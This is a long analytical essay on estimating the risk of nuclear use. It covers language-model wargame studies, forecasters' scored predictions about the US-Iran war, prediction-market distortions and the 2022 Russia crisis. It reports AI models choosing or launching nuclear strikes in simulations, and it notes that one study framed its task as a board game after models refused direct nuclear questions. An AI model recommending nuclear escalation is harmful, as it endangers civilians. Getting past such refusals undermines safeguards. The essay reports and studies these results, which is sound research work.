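The rules probably account for some of this. Territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, a larger gap between the two actions moved more territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who held back therefore lost territory whenever the other did not. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon might gain territory but still lose allies, trade and the next election.

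The 95 percent figure also fits history badly. If human leaders had the same chance of using nuclear weapons in every crisis of this kind, they would get through two crises without nuclear use only once in 400 times. The simplest explanation is that the models in this game were much readier to use nuclear weapons than people are. It is also possible, as Payne suggests, that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than it looks because it has not yet come under enough pressure.

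The effect of deadlines is a more useful result. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different stories, so other details in those stories may have contributed. Still, the effect would be easy to test on people, and leaders do set deadlines, as Trump did on 7 April when he threatened Iran and gave it until that night.

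*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of long games. Scholars of international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios in which a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states. The model has to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Varying the countries and wording produced 5,916 questions, which eight models each answered five times.

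The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear options appeared in 31 percent of answers advising North Korea and 10 percent of those advising the United States.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers pose the questions. In an earlier version of the benchmark, models answered with a single letter. In the revised version, they wrote out their reasoning first, and the researchers shuffled the options. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers rose from about 7 to 15 percent, while the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, fell from 31 to 20 percent. Describing the threat as existential and mentioning a large nuclear strike made GPT-5.2 less likely to choose a nuclear option in the earlier version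 but more likely in the revised one. Jensen and colleagues changed several things between versions, so the reason isn't clear.

### An opponent that cannot retaliate

The closest match to a strike on a non-nuclear state is the game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance and asked nine language models to advise Alpha in the tenth and final round. A nuclear launch eliminates Beta and wins the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. In the three versions of the game, Alpha is losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it will win without a launch.

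Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version, including the one where Alpha had already won. Others held back when a launch was unnecessary. When Alpha was far ahead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the instructions were translated into Japanese, and rose to 93 percent when the English instructions also told it to reason in English.

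All three recent studies included GPT-5.2, and at first sight the lack of retaliation seems to make models more likely to use nuclear weapons.

| Study | Opponent | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used or recommended using a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Has nuclear weapons | Win territory over many turns | 17% of games without a deadline, 100% with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Results not split by nuclear status | Recommend one of five responses | Less than 0.01% of answers |
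| Touchent | Has none | Choose the last move of a game | 93–100% of runs |

But the studies differ in too many other ways. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leadership "expects you to WIN" and never mentioned civilians, allies or law. Touchent also deliberately made launching the best move under the rules, and presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 may have launched because the game didn't penalize launching, which it pointed out in one of its Japanese runs.

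A proper test would use Touchent's game but give Beta nuclear weapons in half the runs. None of the three studies did this. Some evidence suggests that other restraints matter when retaliation is impossible. In the English runs where Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet launched 8 percent of the time when its reasoning contained moral words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and 65 percent of the time when it didn't. Touchent's study can't show whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced both together.

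### From models to leaders

All these runs measure how particular models behave under particular instructions. Using them to estimate what a president would do requires further evidence, starting with how people play the same game. None of the three recent studies has a human comparison group. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne cites it as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive.

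The models' choices would have to change as people's do when the crisis changes, not just match the average human answer. If taking away the opponent's nuclear weapons doubled nuclear use among human players, it should roughly double nuclear use among models too. A model that passed this test for many changes could be useful even if it were always too aggressive, because researchers could correct for a constant error. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues for using such simulations only where researchers can show they are valid. So far, researchers have mostly checked models on more ordinary behaviour. The checks listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) include personality questionnaires and games about trusting a stranger with money.

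Even a model that matched human players perfectly would differ from real leaders as much as those players do. Researchers could narrow this gap by having models predict leaders' decisions in conventional crises that took place after the models' training ended, so that the outcomes could not be in the training data. The wars of 2025 and 2026 offer dozens of these decisions, such as Iran's choice of targets or Trump's reversals. But a model that predicted all of them well might still be wrong about an order to use nuclear weapons, for which the only examples are from 1945.

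Models' behaviour matters more directly if officials ask them for advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in The Washington Post that Claude was central to the US campaign in Iran. That does not mean anyone consulted it about nuclear weapons. If someone did consult a model, its answer could vary by chance. For 24 percent of the benchmark's escalation questions, a model's five answers to the same question included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for 11 percent they included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

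## What did forecasters say about the strikes on Iran, and how did they do?

We can check forecasts about the war on Iran against events because several groups published probabilities with deadlines, many of which have now passed. One of these groups is Sentinel, which publishes a weekly roundup of global risks. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up Samotsvety's estimates for London, co-founded it. Sentinel's figures combine several forecasters' answers, and the range in brackets after a figure runs from the lowest answer to the highest.

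The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

### June 2025

Sentinel's *US bombs Iran, India again rejects water treaty* (2025) appeared just after the United States had struck Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz.

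| Event | Forecast (range) | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran strikes a US base in the Middle East by the end of August | 67% (55–75%) | Yes | 0.11 |
| Iran blocks the Strait of Hormuz or attacks a tanker there by the end of August | 28% (15–42%) | No | 0.08 |
| Khamenei is killed or flees Iran by the end of 2025 | 65% (32–90%) | No | 0.42 |
| The Islamic Republic falls by the end of 2025 | 59% (23–90%) | No | 0.35 |
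| A nuclear weapon goes off in the Middle East within 12 months | 0.07% (0.01–0.7%) | No | under 0.000001 |

The forecast about the base came true almost immediately, when Iran fired at the US air base in Qatar on 23 June. The question was simple, but a reader still asked in the comments whether an attempted strike would count or only a successful one.

The two forecasts about the regime were poor. Khamenei was still alive at the deadline. He died two months later in the strikes of 28 February 2026 (RANE, *The Weekly Rundown*, 2026), and the Islamic Republic still exists. Three of the forecasters had argued about the regime on Sentinel's podcast *Iranian Regime Change?* soon after the June ceasefire. Vidur Kapur put the chance that it would fall by the end of the year at 15 percent, Sempere at 25 percent, and a colleague named Lisa at 60 to 70 percent.

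The forecasters agreed fairly closely on the base rate for a government falling. Sempere counted the governments that had fallen in neighbouring countries over 25 years and got 2 to 4 percent a year. Kapur counted Iran's own coup of 1953 and revolution of 1979 and got a similar figure. They disagreed about how much to adjust the base rate for the news. Lisa thought the killing of so many commanders and Khamenei's near silence justified raising the estimate from a few percent to more than half. Kapur replied that the regime could replace dead commanders and that no mass protests had broken out. Kapur scored 0.02 and Lisa scored about 0.42.

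One case like this is weak evidence that forecasters should stay near the base rate, and that advice would be hard to apply to nuclear use anyway. A forecaster who answered "almost zero" every year since 1945 would have an excellent record, and would keep it until someone used a nuclear weapon.

Most of the forecasters thought the June strikes had lowered the chance of a nuclear detonation in the region over both the next 12 months and the next decade. They reasoned that the United States and Israel would almost certainly notice an Iranian rush to build a bomb, that many of Iran's nuclear scientists were dead, and that Israel was very unlikely to feel threatened enough to use its own nuclear weapons. They also believed that the Trump administration had probably at least evaluated using a tactical nuclear weapon on Fordow, but that Trump was exceptionally unlikely to use one.

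The twelve months ended in June 2026 with no nuclear detonation, despite a second and much larger war. The forecast therefore gets a nearly perfect Brier score, but so would a forecast of 1 percent, which would have scored 0.0001 (0 is perfect).

### February 2026

On 16 February, with a second American aircraft carrier on its way to the region, Sentinel (2026) gave a 69 percent chance of a US strike before April and a 48 percent chance of one before July. Taken literally the two figures contradict each other, since any strike before April is also a strike before July. They make sense if the second one assumes that no strike has happened by April. The chance of a strike before July is then

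$$0.69 + 0.31\times 0.48 \approx 0.84.$$

A week later the group gave three figures that were, this time, consistent with each other. The table compares them with the Polymarket prices that Persian Popoff, an anonymous tracking site, recorded in *SITUATION REPORT February 22, 2026 22:00 UTC* (2026) and *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026).

| US strike on Iran by | Sentinel, 23 February | Polymarket, 22 February | Polymarket, 25 February |
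|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | – | 20% | 10% |
| 8 March | 38% | – | – |
| 15 March | – | 46% | 47% |
| 31 March | 66% | 57% | 61% |
| 30 June | 79% | 67% | 69% |

The strikes came on 28 February. Sentinel's three forecasts therefore score

$$(1-0.38)^2\approx 0.38,\qquad (1-0.66)^2\approx 0.12,\qquad (1-0.79)^2\approx 0.04.$$

Two of the three results look very good, but one event settled all three questions, because a strike before 8 March is also a strike before the end of March and before the end of June. The group's answers amount to a single forecast of timing: 38 percent for a strike by 8 March, 28 percent for the rest of March, 13 percent for April to June, and 21 percent for no strike by then. The strike came in the first period, to which the group had given 38 percent. If Trump had decided to make a deal instead and left Iran alone until July, the same three forecasts would have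 scored 0.14, 0.44 and 0.62, and the group's record would have looked bad.

On the two deadlines they share, Sentinel did slightly better than Polymarket's prices from the day before, which score 0.18 for March and 0.11 for June. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site used by amateurs, *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026) stood at 75 percent on 21 February for a strike before 26 December, up almost 13 points in a month. That scores 0.06, though on a much easier deadline. All three gave better than even odds of a strike by their latest deadline, but one strike is too little evidence to rank them.

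Polymarket's price for a strike by 28 February halved between 22 and 25 February, apparently because traders grew more hopeful about the talks in Geneva. Trading then surged about an hour before the bombing (Overton 2026, *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?*). The Block reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged several new accounts that together made roughly $1 million from bets placed shortly before the attack. If those traders had inside information, part of the market's apparent skill came from leaks, which reached the market too late to help anyone except the traders.

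AllMind AI's *AI forecasts possible US strike on Iran using public data* reports the strike dates given by four AI chatbots: Grok named 28 February, ChatGPT 1 March and then 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 to 8 March. Grok was right, but Trump had publicly set a deadline of 10 to 15 days on 19 February, so all four were guessing dates close to it and one of them was fairly likely to be right. The chatbots' dates came without probabilities, so they can't be scored in the same way as the other forecasts. No AI forecasting system seems to have published a probability of nuclear use in this war.

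### Once the bombing had started

Sentinel kept forecasting through the spring, and Sempere (2026) published the results each week in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. In mid-March the group expected major American operations to end around 19 April, with a range of 28 March to 10 May. The ceasefire came on 7 April, within that range. Many of the group's other forecasts were less accurate.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast (range) | Did it happen? | Brier score |
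|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Hormuz shipping back to 75% of its pre-war level before May | 61% (50–75%) | No | 0.37 |
| 30 March | At least 1,000 US troops on the ground in Iran before July | 66% (55–80%) | No | 0.44 |
| 13 April | US still blockading Iran on 1 June | 28% (15–55%) | Yes | 0.52 |
| 13 April | Hormuz shipping back to 60% of its pre-war level by 1 June | 38% (21–70%) | No | 0.14 |
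| 20 April | US-Iran hostilities still going on 3 November | 20% (5–40%) | Almost certainly yes | 0.64 |
| 20 April | More than a month of free shipping through Hormuz by 3 November | 55% (45–64%) | No | 0.30 |

The newsletter did not define "hostilities", so the answer to that question depends a little on the definition. But US forces struck Qeshm Island on 2 November, the day before the deadline, and the two sides were still exchanging fire in December, so the answer is very probably yes. On shipping, the forecasters had decided in advance that passage through Iran's "toll booth", where ships paid for permission to cross, would not count as free.

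These six are a selection, and they overlap. Shipping stayed low and the blockade stayed in place largely because the war did not end, so the table partly records one mistake several times. Still, forecasters kept making that mistake. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) reports that traffic through the strait passed 60 ships on 24 June, by far the most in a day since the war began, but fell again after Iran fired on a ship. Somewhat encouraged by that day, the group gave a 43 percent chance that the weekly average would be above half the pre-war level on 15 July, and a 71 percent chance for 15 October. The United States restored its blockade on 14 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and Iran was still setting conditions for reopening the strait in December, so traffic was almost certainly below that level on both dates.

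The forecast about ground troops shows how unstable such estimates can be. The group put the chance of 1,000 American troops in Iran before July at 37 percent on 23 March, 66 percent on 30 March and 39 percent on 6 April. In the meantime, Marines had arrived in the region and Trump had talked about seizing Iran's main oil terminal, so some change in the forecast was reasonable. But an event tree using the 30 March figure would have had nearly twice the risk on that branch as one using the figure from a week earlier or later.

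On 6 April the group gave a 20 percent chance that the United States and Israel would end hostilities by 21 April. The ceasefire came on 7 April, but a naval blockade followed within a week, so whether hostilities ended is open to dispute. The forecast scores 0.64 if the ceasefire counts as an end and 0.04 if it doesn't.

### The odds on nuclear use

By mid-March, people close to the White House were talking publicly about nuclear weapons. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, worried that Israel might use one, and former House speaker Newt Gingrich seemed to suggest using thermonuclear explosions to blast a new waterway for oil. On 16 March, Sempere reported that Sentinel's forecasters still considered nuclear use in the Middle East by the end of 2026 extremely unlikely. Some put the probability below 0.1 percent and others between 0.1 and 1 percent.

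Their estimate was roughly the same as in June 2025, although the war was now far larger. Two days after the roundup, the Zenodo odds model described earlier gave a 25 to 55 percent chance of American or Israeli nuclear use. The March range predates the argument about Pickaxe Mountain by seven months, so it doesn't reflect Trump's promise to "take a shot" at the site or anything that followed. In 2025 the group thought nuclear use exceptionally unlikely at Fordow, which, like Pickaxe Mountain, is a buried site that conventional bombs might not destroy.

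In the same month, Manifold's *U.S. – Iran nuclear milestones in 2026* put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in a direct conflict between the two countries at 2 percent, at least twice the highest Sentinel forecast. The rules cover any nuclear weapon used in such a conflict, so an Israeli one would apparently count. Traders also put the chance of an explicit nuclear threat by either government at 30 percent. Trump's April threat to a "whole civilization" would not have counted, because the rules require explicit nuclear wording.

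The 2 percent deserves very little weight. The market had six answers, and total trading across them was 615 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user. One person with a new account could have moved the price a lot, and other traders had little reason to correct it.

Trading in real money brings other distortions. Suppose a contract on nuclear use trades at 2 cents in early March and pays a dollar if an attack happens by the end of the year. A trader who thinks the price is too high can bet against it for 98 cents and, if there is no attack, get a dollar back in ten months, for a profit of 2 cents. The same 98 cents in a savings account at 4 percent would have earned more than 3 cents without any risk. Even someone *certain* that no attack is coming should therefore not make the bet, unless the exchange pays interest on stakes.

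If $q$ is the trader's own probability and $r$ is the interest they give up over the period, betting against the event is worthwhile only while the price is above

$$p = 1-\frac{1-q}{1+r}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ percent and $r = 3.3$ percent, $p$ is 3.3 percent. Sceptics stop selling at that price, so a few eager buyers can hold it there, at more than thirty times the probability the sceptics assign. With a month left, $r$ is only about 0.33 percent, and the same sceptics would keep selling until the price fell to 0.4 percent. The price of such a contract can therefore fall through the year even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

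A second distortion pushes the price down. A bet on nuclear use pays out only in a world where someone has used a nuclear weapon, and a dollar may be worth much less there. The exchange might have closed, or the winner might be dead. Let $v$ be the value of a dollar after the attack compared with a dollar without one. A buyer should then pay no more than

$$p=\frac{qv}{qv+1-q}.$$

A buyer who believes there is a 2 percent chance of general nuclear war, and expects a payout afterwards to be worth a tenth of its normal value, should offer only 0.2 cents for a contract that pays $1. The payout's relative value, $v$, would be close to 1 after a strike on a remote Iranian mountain, because banks in New York would open as usual. Prices should therefore be least informative about the worst outcomes.

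A winner might also not get paid in full. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had a market on whether Khamenei would be removed from power. The Block reports that when he died, Kalshi used a "death carveout" clause to settle the bets at the last traded price instead of paying out on his removal. Anyone thinking of betting on a nuclear attack could reasonably expect a similar settlement.

Exchanges have also been reluctant to keep such markets open. The Polymarket contract that briefly showed 22 percent had three deadlines, at the end of March, June and December 2026. HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market* reports more than $838,000 in trading on it and over $1.7 million on a version for 2025. The contracts on the date of a US strike had drawn about 500 times as much as the 2026 version. Polymarket closed the market and, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet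 on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, removed the record of it, while many older bets that have paid out remain on the site. Readers therefore can no longer see there how the prices moved during the first days of the war.

Kalshi's chief executive told critics that "regulated prediction markets are not allowed to do war markets." Polymarket kept adding war markets, including more than a dozen new contracts on the Iran conflict in the first days of the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *War Bets Expand on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026). Nuclear bets may not have disappeared for good, since in June *Ataque nuclear de Israel o nueva pandemia* (Anido, 2026) listed an Israeli nuclear attack among the strangest wagers of the "new global casino". Some of the other war markets must be fairly small, since *US Iran Polymarket Odds* (Francis, 2026) treated a single $16,000 bet on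 a US invasion as news in October.

Ordinary financial markets are much larger, and Sempere tried to read a probability out of one of them. On 6 April oil cost $110 a barrel. If it would go to $150 should the war escalate and to $80 should it end, then

$$110 = 150p + 80(1-p),$$

which gives a 43 percent chance of escalation. He called the method very crude, and it can't be stretched to nuclear use. If a nuclear strike would send oil to $300, a 0.5 percent chance of one adds about a dollar to the price. On 9 March alone the price had swung between $118 and about $93.

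### Is skill at the early steps evidence of skill at the last one?

Forecasters have a scored record on whether the United States would strike, whether Iran would hit back and whether the Strait of Hormuz would reopen. They have given low probabilities that a conventional war would lead to a nuclear detonation, and none has occurred so far.

There is some reason to trust people who forecast the early steps of a conflict well to forecast nuclear use too. Working from base rates, reading the exact wording of a question and revising estimates by measured amounts should help with any forecast. The probabilities of the early steps are also multiplied into the estimate of nuclear risk, so judging them well improves the result. The expected length of the war matters a good deal. Suppose each month of fighting carries a 0.02 percent chance of nuclear use (an invented figure). A forecaster who expects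 two more months of war gets 0.04 percent, and one who expects eight gets 0.16 percent. If Sentinel's forecasters built their estimates this way, their tendency in 2026 to expect a quicker return to normal would make their estimates of nuclear risk too low.

But most of the uncertainty is about whether a strike would lead to nuclear use. Sentinel's February forecasts of a US strike ranged from 38 to 79 percent depending on the deadline, a factor of about two. In June 2025, its forecasters' estimates of the chance of a nuclear detonation ranged from 0.01 to 0.7 percent, a factor of 70, even though they were all answering the same question with the same deadline. They had also read the same news and discussed it with each other. Knowing whether and when the bombing would start would have narrowed that range very little.

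Estimating the risk of nuclear use is also a different kind of task from answering the scored questions, which mostly test whether a forecaster can tell a 40 percent event from a 70 percent one. Those questions resolve within weeks, so a forecaster who is too bold or too timid can find out and adjust. Estimating nuclear use means telling a 0.05 percent risk from a 0.5 percent one. Kwong and colleagues point out that because nuclear use is so rare, forecasters lack the data they normally use to calibrate their skills. They doubt that even the one real case, the bombing of Japan, helps much, partly because Japan did not know that the weapon existed, so the United States could not have threatened to use it to force a surrender beforehand.

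A forecaster's record on other very unlikely events would be closer evidence. In March, for example, Sentinel put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan before July at 0.5 percent. A few hundred forecasts of that size, on unrelated subjects, would at least show whether events it gives a 0.5 percent chance happen closer to one time in 200 or one time in 20. Its record on Trump's decisions may also be relevant, since he would give any American nuclear order. In late March the group thought he would probably send troops into Iran, and he didn't. That is a slight reason to think it overrates his readiness for drastic steps, but I would not adjust the nuclear figure for it, because sending Marines to an island is so different from ordering a nuclear strike.

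## Why can these estimates hardly be checked?

The Sentinel forecasters who expected the Islamic Republic to fall in 2025 knew by New Year that they had been wrong. Forecasters who put the chance of nuclear use at 0.1 percent or at 5 percent get no such correction. If the war ends without a nuclear detonation, both can say that this was the most likely result.

### How forecasts are normally tested

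The simplest test is calibration, which checks whether events happen as often as the forecaster predicted. If someone makes 100 well-calibrated forecasts of 10 percent, about ten should come true, and the count will usually fall between seven and thirteen. If 25 come true, the events were much more likely than the forecaster estimated. It takes 10,000 forecasts of 0.1 percent to run the same test with ten expected events.

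Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Scoring rules such as the Brier score also reward people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is a *proper* rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

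$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for error, which is zero only when $f=p$.

This penalty works well for ordinary questions. Someone who says 40 percent when the truth is 70 percent pays $0.3^2$, or 0.09, per question. Now suppose that the true risk of nuclear use is 0.1 percent per crisis. A forecaster who says 1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten and pays

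$$(0.01-0.001)^2\approx 0.00008,$$

less than a thousandth as much. One who declares nuclear use impossible pays only 0.000001.

After each quiet crisis, the penalty is about 0.0001 smaller for the forecaster who said 0.1 percent than for the one who said 1 percent. A single nuclear detonation would erase the lead from about 180 quiet crises. Their ranking therefore depends mostly on whether a detonation occurs while someone is keeping score.

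(Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It punishes a forecast of zero infinitely if the event occurs. It does nothing of the kind while the event stays away.)

### How many quiet crises would settle it?

Suppose that one analyst puts the risk of nuclear use at 1 percent per crisis and another at 0.1 percent, and that crises are independent. After $n$ crises without nuclear use, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate is $(0.999/0.99)^n$.

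| Quiet crises in a row | Chance if the risk is 1% | Chance if the risk is 0.1% | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 6 to 1 |
| 331 | 3.6% | 72% | 20 to 1 |

Odds of 20 to 1 are a fairly ordinary standard of evidence, and reaching them takes

$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)}\approx 331$$

crises. Wars between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state have come about once a decade since 1945, on the earlier count of eight. At that pace the analysts would wait 3,300 years. Even if the lower figure is correct, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one of the 331 crises ends in nuclear use, and one such case multiplies the odds by ten in the other direction.

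Forecasters learn much faster when the events are common. If the events happen 70 percent of the time, about 16 questions are enough on average to favour an estimate of 70 percent over one of 40 percent by 20 to 1. Telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes more questions, because their forecasts are closer together. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, puts the number at around 100 separate questions. The project, which was the research programme that first identified superforecasters, needed nine months for that many.

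In an article on the risk of nuclear war, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) argue that explicit probabilities help people see "where we've gone wrong". They do if the probabilities are fairly large or the questions are settled often. For nuclear use, we learn very little even when a forecast's deadline passes. In October 2022, Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia didn't, so the forecast's squared error was 0.026, compared with 0.0001 for a forecast of 1 percent. Despite this large gap, the outcome is only weak evidence for the lower forecast, because a year without nuclear use had a 99 percent chance under that forecast and an 84 percent chance under Samotsvety's, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

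Checking the forecasts to 2045 in the survey that the Belfer Center describes will be even less informative. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 5 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. If two decades pass without one, the odds favoring the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' will rise by about 4 percent.

### Crises that don't add up

All this assumes that the crises are alike. Suppose one analyst thinks every crisis carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear use, while another thinks ten crises in a hundred carry a 10 percent risk and the other ninety carry none. The first would put the chance of a hundred crises passing without nuclear use at 37 percent, and the second at 35 percent, so we could not tell from any realistic record which analyst is right. But they would give very different advice about the next crisis if it looked like one of the dangerous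 ten.

The record can look reassuring or uninformative, depending on what counts as a case. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, cites a Voice of America count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. None led to nuclear use. If they were 135 independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk per threat would be 2.2 percent. But Perkovich thinks most were only frightening references to Russia's arsenal, or gestures without any change in its nuclear forces, and that just one materially changed the risk of nuclear war. If only that one counts as a trial, the upper bound is 95 percent.

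Conditional forecasts are also hard to check because nobody can score them unless their condition is met. The Carnegie participants estimated how likely a nuclear war was to spread once it had begun, and those estimates can't be tested unless a nuclear war begins. Estimating the added risk of a strike requires two conditional forecasts, one assuming the government strikes and one assuming it doesn't, and its decision always leaves one of them untestable.

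Comparing crises with and without strikes does not show how strikes affect the risk of nuclear use, because strikes are more common in crises that are already dangerous. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with mask mandates. Mandates might reduce deaths, but high deaths also lead governments to impose mandates, so a forecaster could expect more deaths where there is a mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives. The paper's remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. This wording asks about the policy's effect, but there is still no observed outcome against which to score the answer.

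Some forecasts do not even have a deadline. The escalation estimates that Kwong and colleagues collected covered the whole crisis or conflict, however long it lasted. A forecast like this made in the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine would have remained unresolved for years.

### The 50 percent of 2022

Nearly all these obstacles apply to the best-known official estimate of nuclear risk in a war on a non-nuclear state. In September 2022, Ukraine retook more of the Kharkiv region in days than Russia had seized in months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and its forces were also advancing on Kherson in the south. On 21 September, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all its weapon systems to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." US intelligence had picked up Russians talking about using a nuclear weapon, and concluded that if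 the war took a particular turn, the odds of Russia using one would be about even.

Accounts differ on which turn it was. Bob Woodward's book *War* names Kherson, according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024), based on 18 months of interviews with officials, names Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Perkovich also names Crimea.

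| Account | Condition | Chance of Russian nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward | Ukraine surrounds 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson | 50% |
| Sanger | Ukraine breaks the Russian lines and looks as if it might retake Crimea | 50% or even higher |
| Perkovich | Russian lines fail dramatically and control of Crimea is in doubt | Up to 50% |

"Up to 50" and "50 or higher" overlap only at 50. The agencies may have made more than one estimate, or officials may have remembered a single one differently. *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) quotes the figure as "fifty percent or higher" and describes how much about the episode remains contested.

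The forecast can't be checked because its condition was never met, though how close events came depends on what the condition was. If it was the encirclement of Russian troops at Kherson, events came fairly close. The newsletter article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* describes about 30,000 Russian troops pinned against the west bank of the Dnipro with their supply bridges cut. But they withdrew across the river without being surrounded, and Ukraine retook the city in November. If the condition was a threat to Crimea, events never came close, because Ukraine's army did not get that far.

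A conditional estimate of 50 percent is also less informative about the overall danger than it seems, because it leaves out how likely the condition is. Political Wire's *Putin's Nuclear Threats Stir Growing Alarm* (2022) quotes a New York Times report that senior American officials still thought the chance of Russian nuclear use was low around 1 October. They had seen no sign of Russia moving nuclear weapons, and a Pentagon analysis had found few military benefits in using one. Their view is compatible with the 50 percent estimate. If the chance of an encirclement was 10 percent (an invented figure), the chance of nuclear use by this route was 5 percent.

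Mixing overall and conditional probabilities can suggest an alarming trend where none exists. Woodward, in *Excerpts From 'War'*, writes that the assessment went from about 5 percent to 10 percent and then to "a coin flip". If the first two figures were overall probabilities and the third was conditional on an encirclement, the danger may hardly have risen.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

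Anyone judging whether 50 percent was reasonable would want to know what the agencies had heard, but the accounts disagree about that too. ABC News reports that conversations inside the Kremlin showed Putin was seriously considering nuclear use. Sanger describes one of Russia's most senior commanders discussing the logistics of detonating a weapon on the battlefield. In *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, an official told the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto about discussions at "lower levels of the Russian system".

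A president who talks about using a nuclear weapon is much more alarming than junior officers who do. Junior officers work on plans that their leaders will never carry out, and American officers were also planning for several kinds of nuclear crisis that autumn. An analyst who heard only the junior officers and still said 50 percent was probably overreacting, but one who had good evidence of Putin's own view may not have been.

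The accounts also disagree on whether Russia prepared a weapon. Perkovich has heard vague hints of activity that might have been preparation. Sciutto's official said that the United States never detected any such steps, but admitted that it might have missed the movement of one small weapon. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that officials who had seen the intelligence disagreed about its meaning. Outlook's *All the President's Men* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, often found "false precision" in intelligence numbers but felt unable to dismiss this one. Sanger adds that nobody in the government knew how to assess its accuracy.

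### A warning that may have defeated itself

The government acted without waiting to see whether the estimate was right. Sullivan had set up a team in May to prepare for unlikely disasters, and it already had a playbook for a Russian nuclear strike. He now went through moves and countermoves at the Pentagon with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Woodward writes that President Joe Biden told his advisers he would not respond with nuclear weapons if Russia used them on the battlefield in Ukraine. On 6 October, Biden told Democratic donors that the world faced its first direct threat of nuclear use since the Cuban missile crisis.

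Meanwhile Sullivan, Austin, Milley and Secretary of State Antony Blinken contacted their Russian counterparts. American officials briefed the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, so that he could share the intelligence with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a visit to Beijing. Xi then publicly opposed nuclear use in Ukraine. American officials also pressed India to speak to Russia. On 14 November the CIA director, William Burns, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara. Naryshkin first thought Burns had come to negotiate an armistice. Burns told Sanger that when they got to the nuclear warning, Naryshkin "swore that he understood" and said that Putin did not intend to use a nuclear weapon.

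Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. The campaign may have dissuaded Putin, he may never have meant to use one, or he may have meant to only if Ukraine trapped his army, which it didn't. One official Sciutto quotes thought that pressure from China and India may have helped but said "I can't demonstrate this positively". Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, reviews the main theories of why states refrain from nuclear use and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain the Russian case to some degree. Deterrence and the nuclear taboo are the strongest candidates.

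Ukrainian troops entered Kherson on 11 November, three days before the Ankara meeting, so Burns's warning there cannot explain why Russia held back during the retreat. The earlier calls and Xi's statement might. If the feared trigger was Crimea, the danger had not passed by 14 November, and the meeting could still have mattered.

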